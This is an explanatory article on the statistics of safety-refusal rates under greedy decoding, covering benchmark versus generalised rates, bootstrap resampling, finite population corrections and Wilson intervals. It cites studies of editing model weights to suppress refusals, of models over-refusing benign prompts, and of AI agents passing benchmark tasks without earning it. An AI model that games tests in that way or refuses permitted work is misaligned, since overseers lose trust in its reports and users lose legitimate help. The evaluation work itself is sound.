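# How much a safety-refusal rate varies when benchmark prompts are resampled under greedy decoding

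## What is a refusal rate's standard error an error of?

In a safety evaluation of a language model, the evaluator sends the model harmful prompts, such as requests for help building a weapon or swindling a pensioner, and a judge labels each response as a refusal or not. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model refuses. For example, if the evaluator collects one response to each of 400 prompts and the judge labels 360 responses as refusals, the refusal rate is 90%.

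Published results often include only point estimates. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to control what a model refuses, gives point estimates over the complete benchmark file and no confidence intervals. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

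The model refused 360 of the 400 prompts, so 90% is its exact refusal rate on that set. A margin of error must therefore refer to some other quantity that the 90% estimates, and there is more than one candidate.

### What goes into the rate

Evaluators also report two related rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a response judged harmless, whether or not it is an explicit refusal. Suppose a model refuses 360 of 400 harmful prompts and gives vague or useless answers to 12 others. If those 372 responses are judged harmless and the other 28 are not, the harmless response rate is 93%. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses. It is measured on innocent questions that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a Python process", an example from *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a safety-testing platform.

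A model can easily reach a high refusal rate by also refusing harmless requests, so evaluators tend to report over-refusal beside it. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh test prompts, found a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and over-refusal rates. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of the benign prompts.

All of these rates have the same arithmetic form. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) writes the over-refusal rate as

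over-refusal rate = (1/n) × Σ D(M(x)),

where the sum runs over n benign prompts x, M(x) is the model's response, and D is a detector that returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. With harmful prompts in place of benign ones the formula gives the refusal rate, and with a detector of harmless responses it gives the harmless response rate. Each is an average of zeros and ones, so the same statistics serve for all of them.

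The detector D is the judge, and the type of judge varies between papers. *Dialectics of Alignment* uses a rule that compares the opening of a response with a list of stock refusal phrases and returns 1 when the similarity exceeds 0.6, regardless of what follows. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) uses a small classifier trained to distinguish refusal from compliance, and *aiXamine* uses a large language model. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) sorts responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, so calculating a single refusal rate from its data requires deciding how to count partial refusals. Judging errors add further uncertainty, but for now we assume the judge makes none.

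We also assume that the model gives the same answer every time it is run on the same prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every possible next token. Under ordinary sampling it picks a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Under greedy decoding, which evaluators usually request by setting the "temperature" to 0, it picks the highest-scoring token at every step. In practice some variation between runs remains, but assuming exact repetition makes it easiest to see what else can vary.

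Now give each prompt a score of 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of these single scores is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30. It describes how much the prompts differ from one another, and running more prompts of the same kind would not shrink it. The standard error is the standard deviation of the *rate*: how far the 90% would typically move over repeated draws of the data. For scores of 0 and 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

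standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n),

with r the observed rate and n the number of prompts. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. (The bootstrap, which redraws the observed prompts by computer, arrives at nearly the same figure.) The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 87.1% to 92.9%. The 95% belongs to the procedure: over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true value.

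If the evaluator repeats the run on the same 400 prompts, the ideal greedy model returns the same 360 refusals every time, so the refusal rate stays at 90%. The standard error of 1.5 points therefore does not describe variation between repeated runs on the same prompts.

### Two targets behind one percentage

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this ambiguity in February 2026 in report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. Evaluators commonly report the two as one quantity.

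The same distinction applies to refusals. The benchmark pool is the fixed list of prompts from which every evaluation set is drawn. If p is the chance that the model's response to a given prompt counts as a refusal, the benchmark rate is the average of p over the pool, and the generalised rate is the average of p over the wider population of prompts that the pool is taken to represent. Under perfectly repeatable decoding, p is 0 or 1 for every prompt, so running the model once on the whole pool gives p for every prompt in it.

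If the 400 prompts are the whole pool, the benchmark rate is 90% with a standard error of zero. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes a model that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. It scores one half on every run, so its score on those problems has no sampling noise. The textbook formula still uses a variance of 1/4, the largest a yes-or-no score can have, because it estimates how much the score would vary across fresh sets of problems. This greedy refusal benchmark has the same structure, since the model always refuses 360 of the prompts and never refuses the other 40.

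Survey statisticians have long had a correction that connects the two situations. When a sample of n units is drawn at random from a finite population of N, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), because the units already examined add no uncertainty. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, note that the correction removes 29.3% of the standard error when the sample is half the population, and all of it when the sample is the whole population. Assuming the pool is itself a random draw from the wider population, the correction gives the following for a greedy run of 400 prompts with 360 refusals.

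| Prompts run | Size of pool | Standard error for the benchmark rate | Standard error for the generalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8,000 | 1.46 points | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 800 | 1.06 points | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 1.5 points |

Running more of the pool reduces uncertainty about the benchmark rate, and running all of it removes that uncertainty. The pool's small size does not reduce uncertainty about the generalised rate. Results that cover the complete benchmark therefore still leave the generalised rate uncertain.

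NIST's own data show how much the choice of target matters. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, one of them GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in chemistry, physics and biology. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares several ways of computing an interval. The "simple average" method takes the mean over all the questions and divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, the calculation that gave 1.5 points above. Its intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, and a valid method for that target, which also needs no regression model, gave far narrower ones. The simple-average intervals were valid for generalised accuracy, though still the widest of those compared. More trials per question narrowed them, and a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question, narrowed them further but required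 extra assumptions.

The familiar formula is correct for the refusal rate over the wider population of prompts, but it gives too wide an interval for the rate on the benchmark itself. None of NIST's three benchmarks tests refusals, so there is no reason to expect the same ratios of interval widths in a safety evaluation. Under ideal greedy decoding the difference is greater, because the correct interval for the benchmark rate has zero width. More trials also no longer help, since ten greedy runs of each prompt would return the same verdict every time and leave the 1.5 points unchanged.

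Evaluators can also err in the opposite direction. Ye cites work by Zhou and colleagues on code benchmarks in which the model attempts each problem several times. An interval that pooled all the attempts was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Pooling treats all the attempts as independent draws, but Miller points out that several answers to one question are not independent.

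In NIST's comparison, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains how this can happen. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, both with no randomness in their answers, so B will score two higher every time those questions are rerun. But if A gets half of all such questions right, its score on a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, and a gap of two could easily come from which questions were selected. Only the interval for the generalised rate has to allow for that variation, so it is wider, and a gap can be significant for the benchmark rate without being significant for the generalised rate. Similarly, a second model that refused 364 of the 400 harmful prompts would have the higher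 benchmark rate, 91% against 90%, but the evaluator might still have no good reason to expect it to refuse more of the next 400.

Ye holds that an evaluator should target the fixed set when the benchmark itself is of interest, such as when reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed corpus. Wang's view is narrower. It makes sense to care only about the specific questions, Wang argues, when the aim is to memorise them, as with a driving test whose questions are public, or when they matter in themselves, as with famous open problems in mathematics. In most evaluations, the reader wants to know about an underlying ability.

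Wang seems to me to be right about most safety evaluations. The benchmark rate is the right one for a developer checking that a new version of a model still refuses the 400 prompts that the old version was tested on. But most readers of a refusal rate want to know how often the model refuses harmful requests that the evaluator has not seen, because hardly anyone who misuses the model will type in one of the 400 prompts word for word. A claim that the model "refuses 90% of harmful requests" is also about these unseen requests. The generalised rate measures how often the model refuses them, and its standard error is 1.5 points.

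Readers of *Faithfulness to Refusal* have to infer the target. The paper describes its refusal rates as proportions over fixed prompt sets and gives 95% intervals that extend at most 4.4 points either side for sets of 500 prompts. If only those prompts were of interest, the intervals would be too wide. They make sense as intervals for the generalised rate and should be read that way.

### The population that nobody has seen

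An interval for the generalised rate needs a population, and Miller assumes one. He proposes treating the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions". The evaluator is then estimating the model's average score over the whole super-population. Under this assumption, the law of large numbers makes the observed average a sensible estimate of that score, and the central limit theorem justifies the standard error formula. Miller relaxes the requirement of independent draws for questions that come in related groups, but he still assumes that the questions or groups are drawn at random.

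Yet people wrote the prompts, or had a language model write them, and then chose which to keep, rather than drawing them at random. *Beyond Over-Refusal* reports that language models produced the candidates for its 580 prompts, the researchers filtered and corrected them by hand, and each of twelve prompt types had a fixed quota of 25 or 35 safe prompts and 20 unsafe ones. This is a sensible way to build a test that covers its subject, but it is not random sampling, which is uncommon in benchmarks generally. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks included items that their authors had written by hand, 31.2% included items generated by language models, and 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% relied on it alone.

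The classic statement of the objection comes from criminology, in Berk and Freedman's *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2001). They imagine a researcher who has data on the women living in one shelter for victims of abuse and wants to know what proportion would like a restraining order. The researcher could treat the residents as the whole population, but then there is no sampling uncertainty and no conclusion about anyone else. The researcher could treat them as a random sample of residents of all shelters in the area, but this is almost certainly false, because shelters differ in whom they admit and admissions change with the season. Or the researcher could posit an imaginary population of all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman are scathing about this last option, writing that "inferences to imaginary populations are also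 imaginary." Such a population has no existence of its own, and its definition is circular, because it is whatever population the sample would be a random sample of.

Miller's super-population is open to this charge. Hirschauer and colleagues conclude that when a sample is not random and the researcher cannot correct for how it came about, there is no sampling distribution and therefore no meaningful standard error. They say the researcher should then describe the data without using inferential statistics. On that view, the evaluator in the running case should report only that the model refused 360 of 400 prompts.

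The best reply concedes that the prompts were not randomly sampled and interprets the standard error conditionally. If the 400 prompts behave like independent draws from some population, a standard error of 1.5 points means that the rate would typically vary by about 1.5 points from one draw to another. This is a weaker claim than readers of confidence intervals are used to, but it is useful. If an ideal random draw could easily have produced a one-point gap between two models by chance, a less than ideal selection of prompts does not make that gap better evidence. The critics leave some room for this reading. Hirschauer and colleagues allow that a super-population is sometimes a comprehensible idea, and ask anyone who relies on one to say so and argue for it. NIST likewise asks evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

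Stating the assumption requires decisions that the formula does not show, including how wide the population is and what a redraw would keep fixed. The 400 prompts may be a fair sample of the narrow population of prompts that the same authors would have written to the same instructions. But most readers have in mind the harmful requests that users will send next year, and the assumption is hard to defend for that population. The choice of what to keep fixed changes the standard error itself. For example, the pool might contain 360 plainly worded requests, of which the model refuses 342 (95%), and 40 requests disguised as fiction, of which it refuses 18 (45%). The total is again 360 refusals in 400. If every redraw keeps the quota of 360 plain and 40 disguised prompts, the standard formula for stratified samples, in which each type is sampled separately, gives a standard error of 1.3 points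 instead of 1.5. Each figure is correct for a different account of how another benchmark of the same kind would have been produced.

However the redraw is defined, the standard error measures sampling variability and not bias, as Berk and Freedman observe, so it doesn't account for a pool that differs from the population. Suppose 30% of the requests people really send are disguised as fiction, compared with 10% of the pool. The same model's generalised rate is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%, about seven points below the evaluator's interval of 87.1% to 92.9%. Using four times as many prompts in the same proportions would halve the standard error, and the narrower interval would miss by more. An evaluator who knows the true proportions can correct the estimate by weighting each type of prompt by its share of the population, as survey researchers routinely do when, say, men answer a questionnaire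 more often than women. Weighting corrects only for differences that someone has thought of and measured, and reliable figures on how people phrase harmful requests are hard to find.

Some evidence suggests that refusal benchmarks represent rather different populations of prompts. *SSP-Bench* compared models' results on established refusal tests with their results on its newly generated prompts. The correlation ranged from about −0.06 (effectively none) to 0.68 for individual tests, and was 0.73 for the average over the refusal tests. A model's standing on one fixed list can therefore be a poor guide to its standing on other prompts, and an average over several lists can be a better one. These correlations measure how models compare with one another, not the level of their refusal rates, so two tests could correlate perfectly even if one gave rates twenty points higher. A low correlation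 may come from unrepresentative prompts, but also from a test that nearly every model passes or from a different judge.

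## How does resampling the prompts estimate the standard error, and how large is it?

An evaluator with 400 prompts has one sample from a wider population and usually cannot draw another. The bootstrap therefore treats the observed prompts as the population and draws new sets from them. For a plain refusal rate, a one-line formula gives the same standard error, so the simulation is useful mainly for more complicated statistics.

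### Redrawing the stored verdicts

The evaluator runs the model once on all n prompts and stores the verdicts as 1s and 0s. The bootstrap then works as follows.

1. Draw n verdicts at random from the stored ones, putting each back before drawing the next.
2. Compute the share of 1s among the n drawn verdicts.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 B times, where B is usually in the thousands.
4. Take the standard deviation of the B rates. This is the bootstrap standard error.

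None of these steps calls the model or the judge again, so the whole procedure takes a laptop a second or so.

Each verdict is put back after it is drawn because otherwise every redraw of 400 prompts from 400 would contain the same prompts and give the same 90%. With replacement, a typical redraw leaves out about 147 of the 400 prompts and contains some of the others two or three times. One redraw might have 366 refusals and the next 355.

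It is easy to work out how much these counts vary. In the running case 360 of the 400 stored verdicts are refusals, so each draw has a 0.9 chance of picking a refusal, whatever the earlier draws picked. The number of refusals in a redraw therefore behaves like the number of heads in 400 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A single draw has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variances of independent draws add up, so the count has a variance of 400 × 0.09 = 36 and a standard deviation of 6 refusals. Six refusals in 400 is 1.5 percentage points. With r for the observed rate, the same steps give

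bootstrap standard error = √(n × r(1 − r))/n = √(r(1 − r)/n),

which is the formula from the previous section. As B grows, the simulated standard error converges to this value.

Using a finite number of redraws, B, adds a little simulation noise to the estimated standard error. When the redrawn rates follow a roughly normal distribution, this noise is about 1/√(2B) of the standard error, which is 7% at B = 100, 2.2% at B = 1,000 and 0.7% at B = 10,000. In the running example, 2.2% of 1.5 points is 0.03 points, which disappears in rounding. More redraws reduce this noise but add no information about prompts the evaluator never ran, so a bootstrap with B = 10,000 on 100 prompts still has the standard error of a 100-prompt test.

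Evaluators can also get a 95% interval from the redraws by sorting the B rates and taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. In the running case these are about 87% and 93%, in line with the interval from the formula. The percentiles depend on the few most extreme redraws, so they take more redraws to stabilize than the standard deviation does. At B = 1,000 each end of the interval has a simulation error of about 8% of a standard error, and at B = 5,000 about 4%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 5,000 redraws of 200 prompts and fixes the seed of the random-number generator, so anyone who runs the script in the same order gets exactly the same interval.

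Miller says that bootstrapping the standard error of an average is common practice, and that OpenAI's evaluation framework does it. He considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. He is right for a single refusal rate on unrelated prompts, because bootstrapping only approximates a number that the formula gives exactly. Bootstrapping also doesn't help when the formula fails. If the model refuses every prompt, every redraw contains only refusals, and both methods give a standard error of zero.

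### When the statistic is more complicated

The formula √(r(1 − r)/n) overstates the standard error when some scores fall between 0 and 1. Suppose the evaluator counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, and the 400 responses consist of 350 full refusals, 20 partial ones and 30 cases of compliance. The rate is still 90%, but the scores vary less than if they were all 0 or 1. The bootstrap and the standard deviation of the scores divided by √400 both give a standard error of 1.4 points, while the formula still gives 1.5. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied this formula to fractional scores and so tended to overstate the standard errors.

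Ratios are a better reason to use the bootstrap. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues edited the weights of five open-weight models to suppress refusals, and then trained the models further on ordinary data to see whether the refusals came back. They measured how much of the edit's effect survived by

preservation = (R<sub>base</sub> − R<sub>trained</sub>)/(R<sub>base</sub> − R<sub>edited</sub>),

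where R is the refusal rate of the original model, of the edited model after further training, and of the edited model before it. For example, Llama-3.2-3B refused 97% of the harmful prompts originally, 8% after the edit and 63% after further training on example answers. The preservation is therefore (97 − 63)/(97 − 8), or 38%. Three rates enter this ratio, one of them twice, and all three come from the same prompts. An approximate formula for the standard error exists, but it takes some algebra and is easy to get wrong. The bootstrap needs almost no change. Glass and colleagues drew prompts with replacement, kept each prompt's three verdicts together, and recomputed the whole ratio each time. The 95% interval ran from 28% to 49%.

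The evaluator still has to decide what to resample, which matters most when the model has answered each prompt several times. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse what they remember about a user, resamples whole prompts and keeps all the responses to each one, to avoid treating responses to the same prompt as independent. It explicitly assumes that the benchmark's prompts were drawn independently from one distribution. This is the super-population assumption again, which the bootstrap also relies on.

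When the prompts come in types, like the plain and disguised requests in the earlier example, the evaluator also has to choose whether to redraw from all the prompts together or from each type separately. The first method gives the simple formula's 1.5 points, and the second gives the stratified 1.3. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses both. Its audit of existing results keeps the share of each source benchmark fixed, while its test of methods for restoring safety lets the shares vary. A reader can't tell from an interval alone which method the evaluator used.

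Some bootstraps redraw models instead of prompts. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a score computed from a model's internal activations and test how well it tracks the share of harmful requests that get a harmless response under greedy decoding. They bootstrap the rank correlation between the two measures by redrawing the 18 models. The correlation is 0.85, and its interval, from 0.64 to 0.94, describes how it might change with other models. Every redraw uses the same prompts, so the interval doesn't measure how the correlation might change with other prompts.

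Resampling the prompts leaves out other sources of uncertainty. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* names errors by the judge and variation between training runs. Glass and colleagues measured the second by repeating one training procedure five times with different random states. The refusal rates on the same 100 prompts were 13%, 14%, 15%, 15% and 16%, a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for a rate of 14.6% on 100 prompts. In this one case, the choice of prompts contributed about three times as much uncertainty as the randomness of training, though five runs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

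### Expected sizes

The standard error of a plain rate depends only on the rate and the number of prompts. It is the same for a rate and its complement, so a model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts has the same standard error as one that refuses 10% of an equally large set. The same holds for the "attack success rate" or "fulfilment rate" that some papers report, which is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out.

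Common safety benchmarks vary widely in size. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a refusal benchmark with 440 harmful prompts, ten in each of 44 categories, and lists the sizes of earlier benchmarks. In its list, MaliciousInstruct, SimpleSafetyTests and JBB-Behaviors (the prompt set of JailbreakBench) have 100 prompts each. HarmfulQ has 200, and XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. HEx-PHI has 330, StrongREJECT 346, AdvBench 500, HarmBench 510 and Do-Not-Answer 939. ALERT has about 15,000 and SALAD-Bench about 21,000. Later releases may have different counts.

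The table gives the standard error in percentage points, with each benchmark beside the nearest row.

| Prompts | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Benchmarks of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 | |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | MaliciousInstruct, SimpleSafetyTests, JBB-Behaviors |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | HarmfulQ, XSTest (either part) |
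| 400 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | HEx-PHI, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench, AdvBench, HarmBench |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do-Not-Answer |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | (ALERT and SALAD-Bench are larger still) |

Doubling an entry gives the approximate margin of error on either side of the rate for a 95% interval. A refusal rate of 90% therefore has a margin of about six points on a 100-prompt benchmark and about three points on a 400-prompt benchmark. At that rate, a standard error of one point requires 900 prompts, and a standard error of half a point requires 3,600.

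The small standard errors in the right-hand columns are less reliable. A 99% refusal rate on 100 prompts means the model did not refuse one prompt, and the formula works badly with so few exceptions. The small standard errors in the bottom row depend heavily on the prompts being unrelated, because a thousand variations on fifty ideas carry much less information than a thousand separate ideas.

Refusal rates on these benchmarks are often well below 90%, so the larger entries are relevant. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on SORRY-Bench, and 27 of them fulfilled between 20% and 50% of the harmful requests. With 440 prompts, rates in that range have standard errors of 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, fulfilled 30%, so its interval runs from about 26% to 34%.

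Results for single categories are much less certain. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, and its main chart shows each model's fulfilment rate in each of the 44 categories. With ten prompts, the standard error is 16 points for a rate of 50% and 13 points for a rate of 80%. If a model refuses eight of ten prompts about fraud and six of ten about harassment, the difference is two prompts and could easily come from which ten the researchers wrote. The chart is useful for finding broad patterns, such as a category that nearly every model refuses, but even an average over 56 models for harassment is based on the same ten prompts.

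### Two published examples under greedy decoding

Published bootstrap intervals under greedy decoding agree closely with the formula. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activations as it writes to try to make its answers more accurate. They tested the method on common-sense and mathematics questions, not on refusals, but each answer is right or wrong, so the same statistics apply. They used greedy decoding and resampled the questions to estimate the uncertainty that comes from having a finite set of them.

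Glass and colleagues did the same for refusals, using 100 harmful prompts, greedy responses of up to 100 tokens, a language model as judge and 10,000 redraws. The next table compares some published margins with those given by 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). The first four rows are Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B without their method. The last two are Glass and colleagues' refusal rates for the original SOLAR-10.7B and for Qwen3-14B after the edit and further training. Some of Glass and colleagues' intervals are asymmetrical, so the table gives half the width of each.

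| Test | Items | Rate | Published margin | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 34.2% | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 50.9% | ±2.8 | ±2.8 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 254 | 37.8% | ±5.9 | ±6.0 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 229 | 58.5% | ±6.6 | ±6.4 |
| Refusals, SOLAR-10.7B | 100 | 60% | ±10 | ±9.6 |
| Refusals, Qwen3-14B | 100 | 86% | ±6.5 | ±6.8 |

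The small differences come from simulation noise, rounding and the fact that a rate on 100 prompts can only change in steps of one percentage point. The close agreement does not show that the formula predicts how real benchmarks differ from one another. Both columns are calculated from the same observed verdicts under the same assumption of independent draws, so they would agree even if that assumption were false.

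Whether a margin of this size matters depends on the effect under study. The edit in Glass and colleagues' experiment lowered the average refusal rate of the five models from 90% to 6%, and no plausible choice of 100 prompts would hide a change that large. The same 100 prompts could not establish that SOLAR-10.7B's refusal rate of 62% after further training was really higher than its original 60%. Liu and colleagues were looking for smaller effects. On StrategyQA their method raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 58.5% to 63.3%, a gain of 4.8 points with margins of over six points on both figures. They concede that the intervals are too wide for conclusive claims of significance. (Separate intervals are a crude way to compare two results on the same questions, and redrawing the questions in pairs can detect smaller gaps.)

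The same paper also reports much narrower margins, between 0.2 and 0.5 points, for CommonsenseQA with random sampling, where Liu and colleagues ran the model five times at each of four temperatures. At a temperature of 0.2, their method improved accuracy by 3.2 points, and they describe the gains from these runs as statistically significant. Under greedy decoding, the gain on the same questions was 3.1 points, but each result had a margin of 2.8 points and they did not claim significance. The evidence for the method is about equally strong in both cases. The five runs all used the same 1,221 questions, so their margins describe the benchmark rate, while the bootstrap margins describe the generalised rate. Even the ±0.5 margin is therefore far too small to describe the uncertainty about new questions.

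### Running only part of the pool

Evaluators sometimes run a random subset of a benchmark to save time or money. If they want to estimate the refusal rate on the full benchmark, the finite population correction applies because they draw the subset without replacement.

Suppose the pool has N prompts, the model refuses a share p of them under ideal greedy decoding, and the evaluator runs n. Drawing a refusal leaves slightly fewer refusals for the next draw, so any two draws have a small negative covariance. Its size follows from a simple observation. If the evaluator draws all N prompts, the number of refusals is certain and its variance must be zero. That variance is the sum of N variances of p(1 − p) each and N(N − 1) covariances, so each covariance must equal −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). Putting this into the variance of an average over n draws gives

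standard error for the benchmark rate = √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The second factor is the correction. The version in the previous section, √(1 − n/N), is practically identical for pools of any useful size.

If the evaluator runs 100 of the 400 prompts and the rate is 90%, the uncorrected standard error is √(0.09/100), or 3.0 points. Multiplying by the correction factor, √(300/399) = 0.867, reduces the standard error to 2.6 points. The table shows how the gap between the corrected and uncorrected standard errors widens as the subset grows.

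| Prompts run from a pool of 400 | Standard error for the benchmark rate | Standard error for the generalised rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.5 |

The correction applies only to claims about the pool, and only if the evaluator chose the subset at random. The first 100 lines of a file don't qualify if the prompts are sorted by topic.

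Recomputing the rate on repeated subsets can also make a result look more stable than it is. An evaluator who has run all 400 prompts might check how stable the 90% refusal rate is by leaving out a random tenth of them, recomputing the rate on the other 360, and repeating this a thousand times. The rates will have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, because any two subsets share most of their prompts. The standard error for a new sample of 400 prompts is three times as large, at 1.5 points. Multiplying the observed spread by √(n/(N − n)), here √(360/40) = 3, corrects for this. With subsets of exactly half the pool the factor is 1, so the spread across random halves estimates the full benchmark's standard error without adjustment.

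Subsampling a refusal benchmark and comparing the spread with the formula could not show how much the refusal rate would change with new prompts. When the verdicts are fixed, the spread across random subsets follows mathematically from the share of refusals and the sizes of the pool and subset, so the comparison could only confirm that the subsets were drawn at random. To measure how much the rate changes with new prompts, researchers would need several prompt sets written independently to the same instructions, with the same model and judge throughout.

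*RAS* includes a limited test of changing the prompts. Huang and colleagues computed the internal direction that they associate with refusal from five configurations of prompts, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.939 (1 would mean identical directions). When they scored the model on a different set of prompts from the one that defined the direction, the average alignment score fell only from 0.298 to 0.287. Their measure therefore depended little on which of these prompt sets they used. This is only weak evidence that a refusal rate would also be stable, because their measure averages continuous activations over prompts, while a refusal rate averages yes-or-no verdicts, which can vary much more from prompt to prompt.

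*The Instability of Safety* (2025) subsamples the responses to each prompt, not the prompts themselves. It takes 20 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to the same prompt, generated with different random seeds and temperatures, draws some of them without replacement, and checks whether their majority verdict matches the majority of all 20. A single response matched 92.5% of the time. Agreement reaches 100% when all 20 are drawn because the sample is then the full set, which is also why the standard error in the table above reaches zero at 400 prompts. The 7.5% disagreement for single responses is the share of prompts that one response would mislabel, not an error margin for the refusal rate. If half of the mislabelled prompts moved from refusal to compliance and half moved the other way, the overall rate would not change.

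## When is the simple standard error too small?

The formula √(r(1 − r)/n) and the ordinary bootstrap both understate the uncertainty when a model refuses nearly all or nearly none of the prompts, or when the prompts come in related groups. Many safety benchmarks have both problems.

### Rates near 0% or 100%

When a model refuses all 100 prompts in a benchmark, both methods give a standard error of zero, so both 95% intervals run from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, these intervals mean that the model is certain to refuse every other prompt of the same kind. Yet a model that refuses only 98% of such prompts still has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of refusing 100 in a row. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning it, avoids the usual interval since it implies "certainty simply because no events were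 observed".

When a model refuses all but a few prompts, the interval has some width but is still inaccurate. For 98 refusals in 100 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the usual interval (the normal or Wald interval) runs from 95.3% to 100.7%. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, but cutting the interval off there doesn't correct the lower end, which is too high and matters more for safety.

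The simple standard error is calculated from the observed refusal rate, so it is too small when a sample happens to contain unusually few non-refusals. Such a sample makes the model look safer than it is and also makes the confidence interval narrower.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead. It keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. Take a candidate of 94%. On 100 prompts its standard error is 2.4 points, so the observed 98% is only 1.7 standard errors away and 94% stays in the interval. The normal interval uses the 1.4 points calculated at 98%, puts 94% almost three standard errors away, and leaves it out. Solving for the rates at exactly 1.96 standard errors gives the two ends:

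[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 98 refusals in 100, the interval is 93.0% to 99.4%, centred on 96.2% rather than 98%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the shift as the effect of adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes and half failures. Agresti and Coull's shortcut actually adds two refusals and two non-refusals to the data, then applies the normal formula, which gives 92.5% to 99.8% here.

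The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of refusing 98 or more prompts out of 100, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of refusing 98 or fewer would be 2.5%. This guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but they are usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian evaluator can start from a uniform prior, which treats every refusal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s refusals in n prompts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the endpoints of a 95% interval. Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in that interval.

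| Method | 98 refusals in 100 | 100 refusals in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap percentiles | 95.0% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 93.0% to 99.4% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 93.0% to 99.8% | 96.4% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 93.0% to 99.4% | 96.4% to 99.97% |

The last three methods give nearly the same results, and choosing among them matters far less than avoiding the first two. In the running example of 360 refusals in 400, the choice makes little difference. The Wilson interval is 86.7% to 92.6%, and the normal interval is 87.1% to 92.9%.

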